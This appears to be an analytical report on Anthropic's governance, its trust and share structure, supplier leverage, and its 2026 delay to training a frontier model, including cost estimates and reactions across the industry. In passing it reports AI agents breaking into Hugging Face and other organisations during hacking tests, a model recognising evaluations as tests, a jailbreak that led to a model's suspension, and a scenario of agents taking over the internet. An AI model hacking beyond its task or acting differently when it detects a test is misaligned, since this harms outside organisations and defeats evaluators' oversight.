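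The Trust's majority on the board has also been fragile. On 14 April 2026, seven weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and loops reports that the seat was still empty on 7 October. Because the charter let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie, he and the two other directors chosen by shareholders could have outvoted the Trust's directors for more than four months.

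### A dispute over a release

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic has finished a model that could bring in several billion dollars, but the Trust wants more tests before the launch. Some public shareholders propose a resolution calling for an immediate release.

Each founder's own Class A shares carry 1.6 per cent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven together have 11.2 per cent. Other Class A holders have 38.7 per cent, and the Class F share has 50.1 per cent. The founders have one vote each and decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The table assumes that every outside shareholder votes for the resolution and that each founder votes their own shares the same way they vote within the group.

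| Founders' position | Votes for release | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven oppose it | 38.7% | 61.3% | Fails |
| Four oppose it, three support it | 43.5% | 56.5% | Fails |
| Three oppose it, three support it, one abstains | 88.6% | 9.8% | Passes |

Four founders can together outvote all outside shareholders, although their own shares carry only 6.4 per cent of the vote. Outside shareholders win only when the founders are deadlocked. The Class F share then enlarges the outside majority, which is why the last result is so lopsided.

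Passing the resolution would not by itself launch the model, because the board and management of an American company make such decisions, and shareholders can usually only urge them to act. The four directors chosen by the Trust can outvote the other three if they all insist on more tests, but if one of them sides with management, the launch goes ahead by four votes to three. The Trust could replace that director, though perhaps not before the launch. Directors also do not have to follow the trustees' instructions, and they may honestly disagree with the trustees about how to balance profit and purpose.

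The founders cannot use the Class F share to remove the Trust's four directors. They can overrule the Trust with the employees' support, according to thezvi. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have given up the most money have the most say. They are still unlikely to be neutral in a dispute with the founders, who manage them, and many own stock whose value could depend on the launch. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

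The rules for overruling Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust used to be different. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, pointed out that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and Fortune reported in June 2026 that a large enough majority of investors could end it. Loops found no such provision in the charter and concluded that it must be in the Trust's unpublished agreement. Letting founders and employees overrule the Trust makes sense if the main threat to safety comes from outside investors, but it offers much less protection if the founders themselves come under pressure to release something.

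Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds little in a dispute like this. The prospectus warns investors that the company may give up opportunities for its mission, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but the directors don't have to delay any particular model. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance between profit and purpose, and they are the least likely to object if the company puts profit first.

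### Control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

No separate safety body chooses directors at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes through shares with ten votes each. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI, through special shares that the company created before its listing in June 2026. Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way. In October, Meta announced that it would issue new shares without votes, and a shareholder challenged the plan in court, according to The Legal 500. Founders with this much power can ignore investors who want more caution as well as those who want faster growth. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay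 up to $18 billion over the issue, according to The Straits Times. The founders' share at Anthropic creates the same risk, though seven people share the power and the Trust chooses most of the board.

### Suppliers as a second source of control

Investors without votes can still influence a company that depends on them in other ways. Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers and resellers, and they are also its investors and rivals. Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that both hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes, and that Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12 per cent. Either company is therefore very unlikely to take control of Anthropic's board.

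Financing terms give suppliers more leverage. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports. If Anthropic delayed an important model and missed a target, it could lose access to funding just when its sales were weakest, even if Google did not object to the delay or know the reason for it.

Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion towards Anthropic's chip rent at 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. The loan makes a delay easier to afford now but harder later, as do the company's fixed commitments for compute.

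Anthropic also raises money from the suppliers it pays. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from it. A year later, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, almost a quarter of the money Anthropic raised that week. These companies earn more when Anthropic trains and serves more models, so they have a stronger interest in its growth than most investors do.

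They also have reasons not to push Anthropic too hard. It is one of their largest customers, and it can shift some of its work to other suppliers if one becomes difficult. Its large cash reserves also help it resist pressure. OpenAI was much more exposed in 2023, when Microsoft supplied most of its compute and could offer jobs to OpenAI's employees.

There is no public record of a supplier using its contracts or investments to make Anthropic weaken a safety policy. In the closest documented case of a supplier affecting a release, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. The suspension probably cost Amazon some sales as a reseller.

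### Has a safety body ever overruled management?

A body with a safety mandate shows its independence most clearly when it blocks a profitable plan that management supports. There is no public record of this happening at OpenAI or Anthropic.

At OpenAI, the closest example of a board putting safety ahead of commercial interests is the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman, when the non-profit's board overruled management and put a great deal of money at risk. But the board did not dismiss him to stop an unsafe release, and the decision was soon reversed. Since OpenAI's conversion, its Safety and Security Committee is not known to have halted a model. Management decided on the company's best-known delays, such as those of its open-weight models and erotic content.

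At Anthropic, neither the Trust nor its directors are known to have blocked a release or reversed a commercial decision. Amodei and his colleagues made the company's costly choices themselves, including the restrictions on Mythos and the refusal of the Pentagon's terms. These choices are evidence of what the founders value, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if the founders changed their minds, which is the situation the Trust exists for.

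Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX offer no better example. Meta's independent directors are supposed to approve the safety criteria for its open models, but they are not known to have rejected a release that Zuckerberg wanted.

This silence may be innocent, since managers who expect a refusal may never propose a risky launch, and a committee may settle its objections in private. But a committee that approves everything would leave the same public record, and Stokel-Walker quotes Aprill as saying that companies do not have to publish enough for outsiders to judge how well they are governed. OpenAI and Anthropic could let outsiders tell the difference, without revealing secrets about their models, by publishing how many releases their safety bodies reviewed each year and how many those bodies delayed or changed against management's wishes.

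## Anthropic's 2026 training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. There is no public sign that the Trust or the board demanded this, and Amodei presented it as the company's own choice. In February, Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause, so it had no clear obligation to wait.

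### From the first essay to the second

The delay followed a summer in which several developers lost control of models during tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks afterwards. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause.

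In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement), and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He also feared that a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

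METR's research inside Anthropic later gave his first reason some support. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks. The evaluators would check both the training process and finished models, and report any incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, limited to what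 each side could verify. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, and that Altman said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because worries about AI safety made it a bad time. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since it could first see how investors received Anthropic.

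Anthropic came under commercial pressure again within a week. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, said that the company was considering a new release to counter GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on 3 September, and was discussing internally how to balance new models against profitability. On 22 September, ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release suggests that the essay did little to restrain what Anthropic sold, though it broke no promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

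Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, among the risks to investors. It said it had recently postponed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This is almost certainly the delay that Amodei announced in November. The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

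Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the laws Amodei wanted. From the prospectus, thezvi had concluded that Anthropic would take no steps to slow down on its own except admitting evaluators, and that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI. Amodei's essay went further than thezvi had expected, though the new steps were small.

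### What Anthropic delayed

| Activity | Change | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next frontier model | Moved from November to January | At least six weeks |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused | Until misuse classifiers improve |
| Using a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Not allowed at first | 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier |
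| Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited during testing | Not stated |

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model it has not begun to pretrain, while its pause on releases has no fixed end and affects models much closer to sale. Some news reports confused the two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

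Customers could still use every Claude model on the market. Anthropic's researchers continued other work on future models, and they may use a new model for safety and security research during the 14-day wait. Amodei describes most of the steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But he said Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

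Anthropic is using the delay mainly for security and alignment (getting models to act as people intend). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

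### What the delay could cost

Postponing a training run wastes little computing power, because Anthropic can use the chips for other work in the meantime. If a tenth of its compute sat idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $450 million at the third quarter's rate of spending. Anthropic has had trouble meeting demand, so the real figure is probably much lower.

Lost sales could cost more. If every later stage also slips, the new model will reach customers six weeks late. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, and the table shows what it would lose at that level of sales. The percentages in the first column are assumptions.

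| Increase in sales from the new model | Revenue lost in six weeks | Share of third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | 2.3% |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | 4.6% |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | 9.2% |

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A new model adds much less than that to sales, because most of its buyers already pay for an older Claude model. Still, the figure shows that customers switch quickly to new models and that Anthropic needs to keep releasing them.

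In the worst case, all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models and the whole schedule slips by six weeks. If sales would otherwise have kept growing at their third-quarter rate, the delay would make them about 16 per cent lower. That would cost about $2.7 billion a quarter, based on third-quarter sales, until the company caught up.

The middle estimate of the loss, $0.8 billion, is four times the most that Anthropic could have earned from its Pentagon contract, but less than 1 per cent of its cash. The loss would come well into 2027 and would be larger if sales had grown by then. Anthropic could avoid some of the loss by shortening later stages of development, though that might undo part of the safety benefit.

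The pause on releases costs money sooner. If a new model would raise sales by 10 per cent, each week of delay costs about $130 million. The total depends on how long it takes to improve the classifiers.

Moving staff may slow Anthropic's research more than the training delay does. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress depends on research labour to the power of 0.55. It implies that progress would slow by about 5.6 per cent, or about 20 days over a year, if 100 of 1,000 capabilities staff moved to other work. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and the loss would be smaller if Claude could do some of their former work.

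### Six weeks or three days?

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the same delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use those methods. They mainly lose the help that the new model would have given them if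 it had arrived sooner. For example, if the new model would make research 6 per cent faster, they would lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

Both descriptions can be right, because Amodei is comparing launch dates and Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. A customer who wants a better model in the spring may have to wait the full six weeks. The delay therefore affects Anthropic's sales schedule more than the overall speed of AI. It may still help security, since nobody can steal the weights of a model that does not exist yet, and security staff get the full six weeks to prepare.

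The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it, because it applies to each new frontier model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for two milestones. It also gives an estimate for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
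|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model. They assume that developers keep waiting throughout a period of very fast progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Researchers would lose little by waiting, because they could keep using the previous, only slightly worse model.

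Some critics think this makes the offer almost worthless. In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland is more positive. He wants developers to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate, but he thinks a short wait is useful practice for a longer one.

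### Investors and customers

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, on the day of the second essay and closed at $106.45. This added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, based on the number of shares implied by the offer price. Even if the essay caused only a small part of the rise, shareholders gained far more that day than the delay is likely to cost in sales.

However, the essay may not have caused any of the gain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to buy a new member regardless of its safety policies. The shares were up only about 8 per cent in early trading, so about half of the gain came later, when index funds were more likely to be buying. Other traders may also have bought early because they expected this demand.

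The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November may also reflect other news. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the training delay, and the share price cannot show how investors reacted to that first disclosure because the shares were not yet trading. The rise shows at most that investors did not punish the company for waiting.

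Customers had little reason to react immediately, because the models they used did not change. Their behaviour in September better indicates what might happen if the delay leaves Anthropic behind. Soon after its launch, GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses platform, compared with about 8 per cent for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

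Some investors told Reuters that Anthropic's lead was still safe because large companies are slow to change suppliers. Not every customer wants the newest model, either. One daily user of coding agents, writing in Tech Trenches, avoided Anthropic's latest models for much of 2026 because of quality problems. In December, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5, and that he found OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. If many customers feel the same way, a six-week delay will cost Anthropic less than its warnings to investors suggest.

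### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' main objection is that people outside Anthropic never saw the original date for pretraining and won't see the run begin. The company also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. If Anthropic had simply been waiting for new chips, the delay would have looked the same to the public.

The prospectus gives some reason to believe Anthropic's account, because investors can sue a company over false statements in such a document. Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by inventing the delay or the reason for it. Tech Trenches accepts this argument and believes the company did postpone something. But the prospectus doesn't cover the standard Anthropic has to meet by January, and it appeared before the company announced the 14-day wait.

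Embedded evaluators with enough access could use Anthropic's computing records to confirm when a training run began, or which projects used a new model in its first 14 days. According to Johnson, the company has admitted METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as embedded evaluators. Amodei suggests that evaluators could judge whether a project counts as capability or safety research, but Tech Trenches found no promise that anyone would check the 14-day wait or publish a record of it.

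In his response to the second essay, thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The comparison with banking is also limited because a bank cannot send away supervisors whose questions it dislikes, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. The evaluators make Anthropic's statements more believable but have no power to force the company to wait.

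Another objection is that Anthropic kept selling new products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with launches and fundraising, though it admits that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. The dates don't all fit the idea that Anthropic timed its warnings for commercial gain. It published the delay as a business risk before it sold any shares, when news that its next model would be late could deter investors.

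The staff moves are better evidence that the company is serious. Anthropic moved people off the teams building its next product, and Nolan reports that the first group will do safety and security work indefinitely. The company could quietly move them back, but in the meantime it gives up work that would have helped it compete.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to do this work. A competitor with stolen weights could copy a model that Anthropic had spent a great deal to train, and the restricted clusters also protect the company's research secrets. An ordinary company might postpone an expensive training run for these reasons alone. Safety better explains the alignment work and the pause on releases, although reliable models are also easier to sell.

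Legal and political pressure explains less of the delay. No law required it, and Anthropic had disclosed it before the November election gave Democrats control of Congress. The company was also under pressure from people who had once supported it. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. This criticism may help to explain why Amodei emphasised a delay that the prospectus had mentioned only as a risk.

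### OpenAI's proposals and the rest of the industry

Amodei wants a law requiring companies at or near the frontier to assess risks before training and internal use, undergo independent testing, and accept embedded evaluators. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new model much more capable than earlier ones to improve its successors. The government could also block training or release if safeguards had not kept up with capabilities. Tech Trenches objects that a company with $81 billion from its listing can bear these costs more easily than a smaller rival trying to catch up.

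In the essay, Amodei also supports stricter rules than Anthropic had recently lobbied for. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company was promoting in October would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei argues in the essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic had said it would revise that part of the bill after critics objected, so the change may be genuine, but the bill's final wording will be better evidence of that than the essay.

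OpenAI published its own statement on 30 November, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Altman called for limits on how intelligent such systems may become relative to people. The statement included no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement, so it committed OpenAI to less in the near term than Anthropic's 14-day delay did Anthropic.

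OpenAI's other proposal was more concrete. It published the perplexity of its base models (models that have finished pretraining but not the later stages) and suggested using this figure to track the industry's progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)]

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Regulators could, for example, require extra tests whenever the perplexity of a developer's model fell below a certain level. The measure would miss any abilities a model gains after pretraining, and companies would have to use the same texts for a fair comparison. But it would give outsiders a number to check, which Anthropic's promise to wait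 until it is satisfied does not.

OpenAI had also made costly decisions earlier in the year. After finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests, and the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether it was safe, but OpenAI still released it. On 28 September, the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The pause and the halted rollout both followed specific problems with a model, whereas Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

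Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have announced no comparable delay, although Hassabis and Musk supported the September essay. Meta launched Muse Wonder a month after that essay, and Moonshot and Alibaba released new flagship models in October and November.

A slowdown in the United States might reduce the American lead over China less than these launches suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies release new models later, Chinese companies have less to copy. This would help Anthropic little in its competition with OpenAI, which does not depend on copying Claude to stay at the frontier.

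Amodei expects good practices to spread partly through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Thezvi worries that some candidates may name a safety practice mainly to please Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. Embedded evaluators spread to OpenAI soon after the first essay. They take up some staff time and reduce a company's privacy, but they don't make it release a model later than its competitors.
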